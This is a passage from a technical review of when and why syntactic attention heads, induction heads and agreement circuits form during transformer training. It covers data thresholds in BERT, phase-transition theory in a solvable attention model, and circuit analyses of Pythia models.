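In ordinary pretraining, a model receives new text at almost every step, so the number of steps and the amount of distinct text it has seen rise together. Syntactic heads might appear late because the optimizer needs many steps to find them, however much text is available, or because a model that has seen little text gains nothing from them. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by training repeatedly on a fixed set of text.

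### How much text syntactic heads need

Catteau and colleagues ran this experiment with BERT-small, their 4-layer model. They trained models from scratch on fixed sets of between 1,000 and 60,000 sequences, with five seeds for each set size. Each sequence was 128 tokens long and came from books or Wikipedia. Each run lasted 10,000 steps of 256 sequences, which is about 43 passes through the largest set and 2,560 through the smallest. They masked the same tokens on every pass, because masking different ones would turn a single passage into many training examples.

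A model that sees the same text so often eventually memorises it, and its loss on new text starts to rise. Catteau and colleagues therefore scored each run at the checkpoint with the lowest loss on 2,048 separate sequences. UAS, here the strict version that allows one head for all relations, stays low for small datasets and rises sharply over what they call a characteristic range of sizes, where the loss on new text also changes abruptly. They do not give figures for this range, but it lies within the sizes they tested, from 0.13 million to 7.7 million tokens.

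In longer runs on 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 sequences, the sudden drop in loss and the rise in UAS occur only when the dataset is large enough. Models trained on too little text overfit early. Training covers all of even the largest dataset in 235 steps, so a sudden change after that cannot come from new text.

The four most frequent relations emerge at about the same dataset size. They link prepositions to nouns, nouns to the nouns they modify, determiners to nouns, and subjects to verbs. Catteau and colleagues measured only the loss and the attention scores, not performance on BLiMP or any other grammar test, so it is unknown whether grammatical ability appears at the same dataset size as the heads.

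In its first 59 steps, Chen and colleagues' BERT-base processes as many tokens as the largest of these datasets contains. Its syntactic heads form near step 20,000, after about 340 times as much text. The larger model may need more text, but probably not hundreds of times more. The long wait in ordinary training therefore probably has more to do with optimization than with a shortage of text.

### Phase transitions in the strict sense

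Chen and colleagues use "phase transition" for any abrupt change during training. The term is narrower in physics, where it means that some measurable quantity is not analytic at a particular value of a control parameter such as temperature. No single smooth formula describes the quantity on both sides of that value. This happens only in the limit of an infinitely large system. In a finite system the quantity changes smoothly, though the change may be too steep to distinguish from a true phase transition.

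For example, suppose a quantity $m$ is zero up to a threshold of $\alpha = 3$ and equals $\sqrt{\alpha - 3}$ above it. It is 0 at $\alpha = 2.9$, 0.1 at 3.01 and 0.32 at 3.1. $m$ rises continuously from zero, but its slope changes from zero to infinity at the threshold. Physicists call this a second-order transition. If the error falls in proportion to $m^2$, it has a kink at $\alpha = 3$ and declines steadily after it.

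A phase transition in the strict sense and a sudden drop can each occur without the other. Catteau and colleagues show that specialized heads arise in a simplified model of attention through second-order transitions, with the amount of data as the control parameter. Explaining a steep drop over training time also requires an argument about how fast the heads change.

### A task with one informative word

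The simplified model comes from Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, who studied how it behaves over training time. Each input is a sequence of $L$ vectors with $D$ numbers each, standing for words. All but one consist of random noise. The informative vector, at an unknown position $\epsilon$, also contains a signal built from a few hidden directions $k^*_1, \dots, k^*_F$, which are the same in every sequence:

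$$X_\epsilon = \frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{f=1}^{F} \theta_f\, k^*_f + \text{noise}$$

The weights $\theta_f$ vary between sequences. The task is to return the informative vector without being given its position, which is a crude version of finding the one word that matters for a prediction.

The network has $H$ attention heads, and training adjusts a single vector $k_h$ in each. A head gives more weight to words that resemble its vector, and the output is the average over heads:

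$$a_{h\ell} = \frac{\exp(k_h \cdot X_\ell/\sqrt D)}{\sum_{\ell'} \exp(k_h \cdot X_{\ell'}/\sqrt D)}, \qquad f(X) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a_{h\ell} X_\ell$$

Catteau and colleagues train on $N$ sequences by minimizing the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights, with strength $\lambda$:

$$\sum_{\mu=1}^{N} \frac{1}{2D}\lVert X^{\mu}_{\epsilon} - f(X^\mu)\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\lVert k_h\rVert^2$$

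The control parameter is the ratio $\alpha = N/D$, because the number of adjustable weights grows with $D$. When $N$ and $D$ go to infinity with $\alpha$ fixed, a few numbers describe the trained network completely. The most important is the overlap $m_{hf} = k_h \cdot k^*_f / D$, which measures how closely head $h$ aligns with hidden direction $f$.

### When heads specialize

One version of the task has two heads and two hidden directions. The first direction is always present with the same sign, and the second has a random sign in each sequence. Both heads can use the first direction in the same way, but one head alone cannot handle the second direction. If it favours the positive sign, it will direct attention away from the informative word whenever the sign is negative.

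A small calculation with ten words, ignoring the noise and the constant direction, shows why two heads should split the work. Suppose a head aligned with the flipping direction gives the informative word a score of +3 or −3, depending on the sign, and gives the other nine words a score of 0. In the large-$D$ limit, the error is half the sum of squared differences between the averaged attention weights and the ideal weights, which are 1 for the informative word and 0 for the others.

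| Heads | Weight on the informative word (positive sign) | Weight on the informative word (negative sign) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ignore the flipping direction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Both favour the positive sign | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| One favours each sign | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Opposite heads give the lowest error, but training produces them only when the amount of data, $\alpha$, exceeds a critical value. Below that value, the best solution is symmetric, and both heads have the same vector, which overlaps with the constant direction but not the flipping one. Above it, the heads have opposite overlaps with the flipping direction, which grow from zero at the threshold, as in a second-order transition. In simulations with $D = 2{,}000$ and ten seeds, the errors and overlaps match the theory.

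With a weak penalty on the weights, there is a third kind of solution at intermediate amounts of data. The two heads differ from each other, but only in ways that fit the noise in the training sequences, and neither overlaps with the flipping direction. When this solution gives the lowest training loss, true specialization requires more data. Heads in real networks may likewise have visibly different attention patterns without having learned anything that carries over to new text.

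In another version of the task, every hidden direction has a random weight with mean zero, and some directions are stronger than others. No constant direction exists, so the heads can't do anything useful until they specialize. As $\alpha$ increases, they align with the directions from strongest to weakest, with a separate transition for each, except that directions of equal strength share a transition.

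Catteau and colleagues describe this cascade as a statistical form of simplicity bias. The cascade is a property of the best solution for a given amount of data, so it would occur even with a perfect optimizer. They also calculated that even an ideal method using the same data can detect a direction $f$ of strength $\nu_f$ only when $\alpha\nu_f^2 > 1$. For strengths of 5 and 4, $\alpha$ must therefore exceed $0.04$ and $0.0625$, or 160 and 250 sequences when $D$ is 4,000. The attention heads need more sequences than this, so part of each threshold comes from how they learn rather than from a lack of information in the data.

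The four relations in BERT-small do not form a visible cascade. In the model's terms, they may have similar strengths or depend on something the network has to learn first. Catteau and colleagues suggest looking for separate thresholds among other syntactic relations.

### Why a small overlap grows exponentially

Specialization over training time has a simpler explanation, which takes only a few lines of calculus. In the version without a constant direction, the signal is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so reversing every head's vector leaves the expected error unchanged. The error therefore has no slope at zero overlap. If specialization lowers the error, the surface must curve downward there. For a small overlap $m$ along the steepest such direction,

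$$\mathcal{E}(m) \approx \mathcal{E}(0) - \frac{C}{2}m^2$$

where $C$ measures how strongly the error curves downward. Gradient descent moves $m$ at a rate equal to the slope with its sign reversed:

$$\frac{dm}{d\tau} = -\frac{d\mathcal{E}}{dm} = Cm \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m(\tau) = m(0)\,e^{C\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ is training time. The overlap grows exponentially because a larger overlap produces a larger gradient. Intuitively, a head that already attends slightly more to the informative word gets a clearer training signal.

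The overlap starts very small, at about $\eta/\sqrt D$, where $\eta$ is the size of the initial weights, because two random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. The table uses $\eta = 0.001$, $D = 5{,}000$ and $C = 1$.

| Training time $\tau$ | Overlap $m$ | Total fall in error, $Cm^2/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000014 | 0.0000000001 |
| 3 | 0.00028 | 0.00000004 |
| 6 | 0.0057 | 0.000016 |
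| 9 | 0.11 | 0.0066 |

The overlap grows by the same factor of 20 in each interval, but nearly all of the fall in error comes in the last one. On an ordinary plot, the error would look flat and then drop. The same growth that has been under way from the start causes this drop. Once the overlap is no longer small, the approximation fails and the growth slows.

The time at which the overlap reaches a small fixed value $\varepsilon$ follows from the same formula:

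$$\tau^{\text{spec}} = \frac{1}{C}\log\frac{\varepsilon}{|m(0)|} \approx \frac{1}{C}\left(\log\frac{\sqrt D}{\eta} + \log\varepsilon\right)$$

When $D$ is very large and $\eta$ very small, the first logarithm is much larger than both the second logarithm and the random differences between starting points, which the approximation leaves out. The time divided by $\log(\sqrt D/\eta)$ therefore approaches $1/C$.

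Sagitova and colleagues found that the heads learn a constant direction, when there is one, much sooner than they specialize. The error has a slope in that direction, so all the heads move along it together in a time that does not grow with $D$, whereas specialization takes a time proportional to $\log D$. With $D = 10{,}000$, the heads begin to learn the constant direction at a time of about 1 and the flipping one at about 10. The researchers conjectured that the rescaled specialization time becomes the same in every run as $D$ grows, which would make the change sharp. A heuristic argument and simulations support the conjecture, but they did not prove it.

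### The same curvature sets the data threshold

Now suppose that the training set is fixed and the optimizer finds the best solution. Catteau and colleagues consider the case where both $\alpha$ and the penalty $\lambda$ are very large. The network then has no room to fit noise, so its training error equals its expected error on new data. For a small overlap, the training objective divided by $D$ is

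$$\alpha\,\mathcal{E}(m) + \frac{\lambda}{2}m^2 \approx \alpha\,\mathcal{E}(0) + \frac{1}{2}(\lambda - \alpha C)\,m^2$$

If $\alpha C$ is smaller than $\lambda$, any overlap raises the objective and the heads stay at zero. If $\alpha C$ is larger, specializing lowers it. The threshold is therefore $\alpha_c = \lambda/C$, and dividing by $\lambda$ again gives $1/C$. Together with the result for training time,

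$$\frac{\tau^{\text{spec}}}{\log(\sqrt D/\eta)} \to \frac{1}{C}, \qquad \frac{\alpha_c}{\lambda} \to \frac{1}{C}$$

If $C$ is 0.5, for example, both rescaled thresholds are 2. The two kinds of training may still need different numbers of sequences. Smaller initial weights delay specialization but do not change the data threshold. That threshold rises with a stronger penalty, which has no effect on the specialization time that Catteau and colleagues derive for training with no penalty. The error surface near zero has the same shape in both kinds of training. In a simulation with $D = 5{,}000$ and $\lambda = 3$, both changes occur close to the predicted $1/C$.

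More data helps in this limit because the errors add up over sequences while the penalty stays fixed, so the penalty matters relatively less. More data does not weaken the penalty in BERT training, where the loss is an average over hidden tokens and the optimizer shrinks the weights at a rate that does not depend on dataset size. The threshold in BERT-small more likely arises because a model trained on little text can lower its training loss by memorising the token in each gap, without forming syntactic heads. Hiding the same tokens on every pass makes memorising easier, so the threshold might be lower with ordinary masking.

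### How far the theory applies to BERT

Catteau and colleagues think their BERT results strongly support the view that syntactic heads result from a phase transition that occurs as the amount of data changes. The results do resemble such a transition, but several gaps remain.

The derivation rests on an unproven assumption. It uses the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials that studies many imaginary copies of the same trained network. Catteau and colleagues assume that all the copies are related in the same way, which physicists call replica symmetry. Researchers have proved predictions of this kind for many problems whose loss has a single valley, but the loss here can have several. The agreement with simulations makes the assumption plausible in the cases tested, but Catteau and colleagues say the assumption needs particular scrutiny when the penalty is weak.

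A finite experiment also can't establish a singularity. With dataset sizes spaced 3,000 sequences apart, a steep but smooth rise in UAS would look the same as a singular one. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would give better evidence, by showing whether the rise becomes steeper and whether the thresholds line up after rescaling. Catteau and colleagues also note that the seeds differ most near the threshold. This is expected near a second-order transition, where small disturbances have unusually large effects. But any steep rise whose position varied slightly between seeds would produce the same pattern.

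The choice of checkpoint further complicates the data threshold. The theory describes the best solution for each dataset, whereas the BERT scores come from the checkpoint with the lowest loss on new text. The learning rate affects both the solutions a run passes through before that checkpoint and the critical number of sequences. Catteau and colleagues tried learning rates from half to four times the usual value, with two seeds, and syntactic heads emerged in all cases. The existence of a threshold therefore seems robust, but its exact value depends partly on the training procedure. As a cleaner test, they propose training with an explicit penalty until the loss stops changing.

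Another problem with the explanation of timing is that its exponential growth follows from plain gradient descent, where a tiny gradient produces a tiny step. BERT's optimizer instead divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a weight with a tiny gradient can still move at a normal rate. This could shorten the plateau or change its shape.

The specialized heads in the solvable model do not closely resemble BERT's. Sagitova and colleagues found that with the usual attention formula, each head learns a mixture of several hidden directions, while heads in BERT often respond mainly to one relation. With a different formula, in which all heads share one normalization, each head learned a single direction. The solvable model also has only one layer, and its words have no order or grammar. It shows that specialization can be a phase transition, but it cannot predict when a head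 for direct objects will form.

### Plateaus when the data never runs out

Networks also show plateaus and sudden drops on tasks where every batch is new. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a BERT model with 4 layers of 8 heads to fill in missing numbers in a 7-by-7 grid with about 30% of the entries hidden. The grids are low rank, which means that every row is a combination of a few basic rows, in this case two. If there were only one basic row and the grid began with 1, 2, 3 above 2, 4 and a gap, the missing number would be 6.

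The loss is a squared error with no threshold, the learning rate is constant, and each step uses 256 new grids. Even so, the loss plateaus until about step 15,000 and then drops sharply. Gopalani and colleagues tested the attention heads before and after the drop. In one test they made every head attend equally to all entries, and in another they replaced the early model's attention weights with those of the finished model.

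| Model | Attention | Squared error on hidden entries |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4,000 | Unchanged | 0.2236 |
| Step 4,000 | Equal for all entries | 0.2236 |
| Step 4,000 | Weights from the finished model | 0.2246 |
| Step 50,000 | Unchanged | 0.0128 |
| Step 50,000 | Equal for all entries | 0.2183 |

Always answering zero would give an average error of 0.222. The early model does essentially this, copying the visible numbers and putting zero in the gaps, and its attention heads make no difference. In the finished model, some heads attend to entries in the same row and others to entries in the same column. Without these heads, the error on hidden entries rises almost back to the plateau.

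The parts of the network also learn at different times. The vectors for the numbers are nearly in their final arrangement before the drop, but the vectors for positions group by column only afterwards. Gopalani and colleagues retrained one component from scratch while keeping everything else fixed in its final state. The components that handle each position separately learned without a plateau, as did the vectors for the numbers. Attention and the position vectors still showed a plateau followed by a drop, so learning where to attend seems to be the slow part.

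Matrix completion is a useful parallel to BERT because it also involves filling gaps from context on both sides. But it gives no evidence about syntax, because the position of a gap in the matrix determines which entries the model must use, whereas a verb's subject can be almost anywhere in a sentence.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, tested the role of attention more directly. Their main network has one layer and one head, and it reads a list of numbers, then outputs the sum of each neighbouring pair. Between about steps 50 and 150, the loss hardly falls, but the share of attention on the correct numbers rises steadily. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 made the loss drop sooner, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made the plateau last longer. Starting training with the attention pattern from a trained network removed the plateau,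 but starting with other trained components did not.

These interventions support the idea that attention starts improving, undetected, before the loss falls. In the BERT runs, UAS and the loss change at about the same time, but UAS depends only on which word gets the most attention, so it would miss small early gains. The average weight on the correct word, which Chen and colleagues also measured, would be more informative. If this weight's increase over its starting value grew by a constant factor every few hundred steps before the structure onset, that would be good evidence for exponential growth in BERT too.

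Gopalani and Hu also found that the network's vectors for different output positions become almost parallel during the plateau, then spread apart as performance improves. They saw a similar collapse early in the pretraining of large next-word models. This may be related to the temporary rise in intrinsic dimension that Chen and colleagues interpret as memorisation. If BERT's vectors also collapse, then spread apart when attention begins to distinguish positions, their dimension could rise without any memorisation. Nobody has compared the two measures on the same model.

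### Attention patterns learned one after another

The solvable model implies that several patterns of different strength should appear in order. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, observed this in a small network that predicts the next symbol in an artificial sequence. Each symbol depends on the previous 12, which are divided into three groups of four, and more recent groups have more influence.

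All three of the network's heads first attend to the most influential group, as they do at step 60, although each could attend to a different group from the start. By step 300, one head has moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head has its own. Yüksel and colleagues call the early stage competitive and the later one cooperative. In a reduced version of the network whose heads start out identical, only the first pattern forms, because the heads receive identical updates and stay identical.

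UAS would not reveal a competitive stage in BERT, because it counts only the best head. In such a stage, several heads would track the same relation just after the structure onset, and some would later switch to other relations. A simple way to look for this would be to count how many heads exceed the fixed-offset baseline for each relation at every checkpoint.

Yüksel and colleagues also saw fewer stages with smaller datasets. Even after it begins to overfit, a network trained on 600 samples concentrates on the first two groups and gives the third very little weight. Catteau and colleagues repeated the experiment with a very small penalty on the weights and trained the network to convergence on each dataset. The groups again appeared in order of influence as the dataset grew. This is the best evidence that the cascade also occurs outside the solvable model, because the symbols in these sequences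 depend on one another and the network predicts them one at a time.

### Small jumps under a smooth loss

Most of a training curve can be smooth even if each pattern appears suddenly, because many small jumps at different times can add up to a smooth decline. Suppose a model acquires ten skills, each of which lowers the average loss by 0.1 within 1,000 steps. If it acquires them one after another, the loss falls steadily by 1.0 over 10,000 steps and no single skill stands out. If it acquires all ten at once, the same fall takes only 1,000 steps.

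In the model trained to avoid syntactic attention, overall loss declines gradually, even though gains on text fragments of different lengths come in separate, sudden steps. Chen and colleagues suggest that the decline is gradual because these steps happen at different times. If so, the baseline's loss may drop steeply because many gains come at nearly the same time, but its checkpoints are too far apart to confirm this.

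The visible drop in BERT's loss may need two explanations. Exponential growth could explain why each attention pattern forms quickly, but not why so many predictions improve at once. The syntactic relations may all depend on one ability, such as using word positions properly. This would fit the results for BERT-small, where four relations have the same data threshold.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to search for jumps that the average conceals. It divides the loss in two ways. First, it follows the loss on each predicted token $x$ separately. Then it divides each change in that loss among directions in the space of the network's weights. To a first approximation, the part due to direction $b$ between two checkpoints is

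$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\;\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

The first factor measures how much a move along $b$ would change the loss on $x$, and the second measures how far the weights moved along $b$. The full method adds a correction for curvature. Adding these contributions over training gives one curve for each pair of token and direction, and tokens with similarly shaped curves go into the same cluster.

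Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried POLCA on a small network that adds three-digit numbers, where they knew which digits required carrying a 1. Clustering tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the carries. In the cluster with the highest share of carries, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in one of the clusters found with POLCA.

They then trained a three-layer model to predict the next word on English Wikipedia. Many of the clusters correspond to grammatical constructions. One contains "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and another contains noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Some of the curves drop suddenly long after early training, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens changes smoothly.

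This shows that a smooth average can hide structure, but the evidence that sudden learning is common is weaker. In the addition experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues report that 36% of POLCA's clusters contain a hidden breakthrough. They find the breakthroughs with the same kind of formula that Chen and colleagues use for onsets, and this formula returns a training step for any curve, even a gradual one. A cluster counts if its average step falls after the ordinary loss has levelled off, so the 36% measures how late the changes come, not how abrupt they are.

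Loss can also fall suddenly along one direction without the model suddenly getting better at predicting those tokens. Movement in other directions may cancel the fall, and the smooth ordinary loss on the same tokens suggests that this often happens. For each direction, the method also discards tokens whose loss contribution rises over training, which removes almost half of the tokens in the addition experiment. The clusters therefore show which tokens benefit together from a change in the weights, but showing that the model has acquired a skill would require a separate test of its behaviour.

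Applying POLCA to a masked language model could show whether the structure onset is one change or several that happen to coincide. This would require much more frequent checkpoints than the existing BERT runs provide. In the addition experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the loss on every token every 20 steps, and they acknowledge that this may take too much compute for larger models.

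## Syntactic structure over training in models that predict the next word

A masked model can use a link between two words to predict either of them. A next-word model makes each prediction at the position of the last word in its input so far. In "The dog near the cats chews old bones", it predicts "chews" at the position of "cats". A head that links "chews" to "dog" can only help predict later words, such as "bones", because "chews" is not in the input when the model predicts it. To predict "chews" rather than "chew", the model has to bring information about "dog" to the position of "cats", and those two words have no direct grammatical link.

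UAS therefore means something different in a next-word model. It can still show that some heads follow grammar, but it may miss the heads that carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the position where the model predicts the verb.

### Syntactic heads and induction heads

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) tracked syntactic heads in two groups of next-word models in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*. The first group is three models from Pythia, a public family with many saved checkpoints, all trained on the same text for 143,000 steps. The models in the second group follow the GPT-2 design but have at most two layers. Aoyama and Wilcox trained these small models on 10 billion tokens, in ten passes through a sample of web text. They computed UAS in nearly the same way as Chen and colleagues, using the best head for each relation. Because only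 the later of two words can attend to the earlier one, each pair has one attention weight instead of two.

They also tracked induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains "Marie Kowalski arrived late" and later "Marie" again. At the second "Marie", an induction head attends to "Kowalski", the word that followed the first "Marie", and makes "Kowalski" more probable as the next word. This requires no grammar, but the model needs at least two layers because the head relies on another head in a lower layer. According to Aoyama and Wilcox, Catherine Olsson and colleagues claimed in 2022 that induction heads are responsible for most of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given.

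The test for an induction head uses a sequence of 50 random tokens, repeated once. Token 51 is the same as token 1, so an induction head at position 51 should attend to token 2. The score is the head's average attention, over the second copy, from each token to the one that followed its first occurrence. A high score cannot come from remembering the training text, because the tokens are random.

In the two-layer model, UAS rises abruptly between 16 and 64 million tokens, and induction heads appear at about 64 million. In Pythia, UAS rises at about 0.5 billion tokens, and induction heads form between 1 and 2 billion. In Chen and colleagues' BERT, syntactic heads appear at about 2.6 billion tokens. Part of the difference comes from batch size. The two-layer model trains on about 4,000 tokens per step, so it reaches 64 million tokens after about 16,000 steps, while Pythia reaches 0.5 billion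 after only about 250. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the timing depends on both the number of tokens and the number of weight updates.

Grammar scores mostly rise after the syntactic attention heads form. In Pythia, BLiMP accuracy jumps immediately after UAS does. In the two-layer model, however, it starts to climb at about 4 million tokens, well before UAS rises. It pauses between 32 and 64 million tokens, while the heads are forming, and then climbs again. Some of the ability that BLiMP measures therefore develops before the heads do, perhaps because a model can judge some pairs from short sequences of words.

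### Suppressing the heads

Aoyama and Wilcox also trained two-layer models with Chen and colleagues' syntactic regularizer, at strengths of 0.001 and 0.01. This comes closest to replicating the suppression experiment, though in a much smaller model of a different type. UAS hardly rises under the stronger penalty, while under the weaker one it rises briefly and then falls almost to zero.

Once the heads would normally have formed, the unpenalized model has the highest BLiMP accuracy, followed by the weakly penalized model and then the strongly penalized one. This agrees with the result for BERT and also shows that a stronger penalty does more damage. Both penalized models end with very low UAS but differ in BLiMP accuracy, which suggests that UAS does not measure everything the penalty does. The stronger penalty may remove smaller attention weights that never become the largest in any head,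 or it may do more damage to attention between nearby words in general.

The study does not report the prediction loss of the suppressed models, which rules out a comparison at equal loss like the one for BERT. The lower BLiMP scores could partly reflect that these models are worse at predicting words in general.

A second penalty targets induction heads. Since repeated sequences are hard to identify in ordinary text, the training program computes this penalty on random sequences of 50 to 512 tokens, repeated until they fill the model's 1,024-token window. The penalty keeps the induction score near zero, and the models gain less from more context.

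### Fit to human reading times

The purpose of these experiments was to explain a puzzle about human reading. People generally read a word more slowly when it is less predictable, and researchers use language models to measure predictability. They fit one statistical model to reading times using word length and frequency, and another that also includes the surprise the language model assigns to each word. The improvement in log-likelihood from the first to the second measures how well the language model matches human readers:

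$$\Delta LL = LL_{\text{with surprise}} - LL_{\text{without surprise}}$$

This match improves early in training and then often gets worse, even as the model keeps getting better at predicting text. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler had earlier placed the peak at about 2 billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox found that the amount of training before the peak varies widely between models, but that the peak comes close to when the specialized heads form. This held for three of four collections of reading times, all but MECO, which has known errors such as repeated words.

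A model with no attention layers shows no decline, which fits the idea that attention heads are involved. But induction heads cannot be the only cause, because a one-layer model cannot form them and still shows a decline.

Removing single heads from trained models gave no clear result. In the GPT-2 models, removing heads with high syntactic scores tended to improve the match with human readers, and removing induction heads tended to worsen it. The pattern was generally reversed in Pythia. Aoyama and Wilcox report that none of their 200 correlations remains significant after correction for multiple tests. This is hard to reconcile with their example of a 0.7 correlation across the 48 heads of the smallest Pythia model. By the usual formula, the probability of a correlation that large arising by chance is below one in a million, far under the corrected threshold of 0.00025. The reversal between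 the two model families is a better reason to doubt that particular heads cause the decline.

Suppressing syntactic attention during training had a more consistent effect. At the end of training, the suppressed models generally matched human readers better than the ordinary model did. On Natural Stories, a collection of self-paced reading times, the match stopped declining under the weaker penalty and kept improving under the stronger one. Suppressing induction heads gave mixed results.

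Aoyama and Wilcox infer that the formation of specialized heads changes later training in a way that makes models less like human readers. But after the match to human readers peaks, models that predict text better match human readers worse, so any intervention that damages prediction might improve the match, even if it has nothing to do with syntax. Comparing suppressed and ordinary models at equal loss would test this.

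### Agreement after the model has learned it

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (October 2026), Yao, Boguraev and colleagues study a single construction, number agreement between subject and verb, in ten seeds of Pythia-410m (about 410 million weights) and one run of Pythia-1b (about 1 billion). At several training checkpoints, they look for the parts of the network that control agreement, which they call its circuit.

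A typical pair of inputs is "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The model gets the pair right only if it gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after the first input and a lower probability after the second. At steps 256 and 512, the models always favour the singular verb, so they get fewer than 2% of pairs right. Median accuracy in the ten Pythia-410m runs is 96.9% by step 2,000 and falls to 91.7% by the end of training. Pythia-1b falls from 99.0% to 94.8%. Its remaining errors involve a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb.

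To find out which components matter, Yao and colleagues use the agreement gap $G$, here the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "is" to that of "are". If the example pair had the average values for the fully trained Pythia-1b, the gap would be 3.48 after "The key to the cabinet", making "is" about 32 times as probable as "are", and −3.48 after "The keys to the cabinet".

The first measure, necessity, shows how much of the gap disappears when a set of components $C$ no longer carries information about this sentence. The experimenters run the model on "The key to the cabinet" but replace the activity of those components with its average over many sentences. The second measure, sufficiency, shows how far the components can reverse the prediction by themselves. The input is still "The key to the cabinet", but the components now have the activity they would have for "The keys to the cabinet".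 Writing $b$ for the original sentence and $s$ for the other one,

$$\text{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^{b}}, \qquad \text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}$$

If the averaging reduces the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, necessity is 2.72/3.48, or 78%. If the swap moves the gap from 3.48 to −2.29, it covers 5.77 of the 6.96 difference between the two sentences' gaps, so sufficiency is 5.77/6.96, or 83%. "Are" is then about ten times as probable as "is", although the input still contains "key".

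### Fewer neurons and different heads

Yao and colleagues apply these measures first to neurons, the units in the part of each layer that processes each position separately. They rank the neurons by their estimated contribution at the subject's position, then find the smallest top-ranked group that is at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. The table gives the size of that group for Pythia-1b and four of the ten Pythia-410m runs.

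| Model | Step 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1b | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| 410m, seed 0 | 766 | 152 | 55 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| 410m, seed 5 | 477 | 319 | 311 | 178 | 58 | 29 |
| 410m, seed 9 | 472 | 154 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| 410m, seed 4 | 446 | 357 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

In most runs, a group of several hundred neurons shrinks to a few dozen or fewer, while accuracy hardly changes. These sizes are approximate, because the researchers tested only groups whose sizes were powers of two and estimated the values in between. They also counted only neurons at the subject's position, so the whole mechanism may not have shrunk, since later parts of the network may perform more of the computation.

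The surviving neurons usually come from the earlier, larger group. All 21 in Pythia-1b's group at step 18,000 were already in the group of 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them remain at the end. Seeds 3 and 4 are exceptions. Both had sudden rises in loss late in training, and both ended with almost entirely new groups. Seed 4 also lost much of its ability to handle agreement and then relearned it. Seed 3 kept the ability, but its final group of 30 neurons contains none of the 12 it had at step 50,000.

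The attention heads that carry the subject's number forward are less stable. The next table gives the smaller of each head's necessity and sufficiency in Pythia-1b. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 15 is the last.

| Step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | at most 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
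| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The head in layer 13 takes over gradually, long after the model has learned agreement. Many of the same neurons stay relevant but send their information through the new head instead of the old one. Between step 2,000 and the end of training, the most important head changes in six of the ten smaller models, and the set of three most important heads changes in all ten. Yao and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that the early, diffuse circuit acts as a scaffold for a more specialized one.

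### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the fully trained Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues built a small circuit around the layer 13 head. Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond strongly to plural subjects and hardly at all to singular nouns or words that are not nouns. The head carries their signal to the last word before the verb. Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 then adjust the verb's probability, three in favour of the correct form and five against it. Replacing the activity of those five with its average increased the agreement gap by 25%.

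As calculated above, this circuit's necessity is 78% and its sufficiency is 83%. Using every neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, raises necessity only to 83% and sufficiency only to 88%. Within the head, one of 256 directions accounts for essentially all of the head's effect on agreement.

The circuit also works on sentence types that were not used to find it. For subjects followed by a relative clause, as in "The guard that liked the doctor", necessity is 86% and sufficiency 89%. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, they are 73% and 82%. The circuit works much less well when an adverb comes before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Sufficiency drops to 42%, possibly because the last eight neurons respond only when the preceding word is a noun.

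Yao and colleagues do not claim that this is the complete mechanism. They chose some of the neurons by hand and left out the first layer, where removing the neurons' information disrupts predictions in general. Another head and neurons at the preposition ("to" in the example) still carry part of the signal. At step 5,000, the layer 13 head collects number information almost entirely from the subject, but by the end of training it collects about half as much from the preposition as from the subject. Some of the information therefore travels through an intermediate word, a route that UAS would miss.

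### Memorised phrases and new ones

A model could choose "this sketch" over "this sketches" because it has learned a rule or because the words "this sketch" appeared in its training data. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (June 2026), Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues try to separate these possibilities. Grokking is a delay, seen in some networks, between fitting the training examples and succeeding on new ones.

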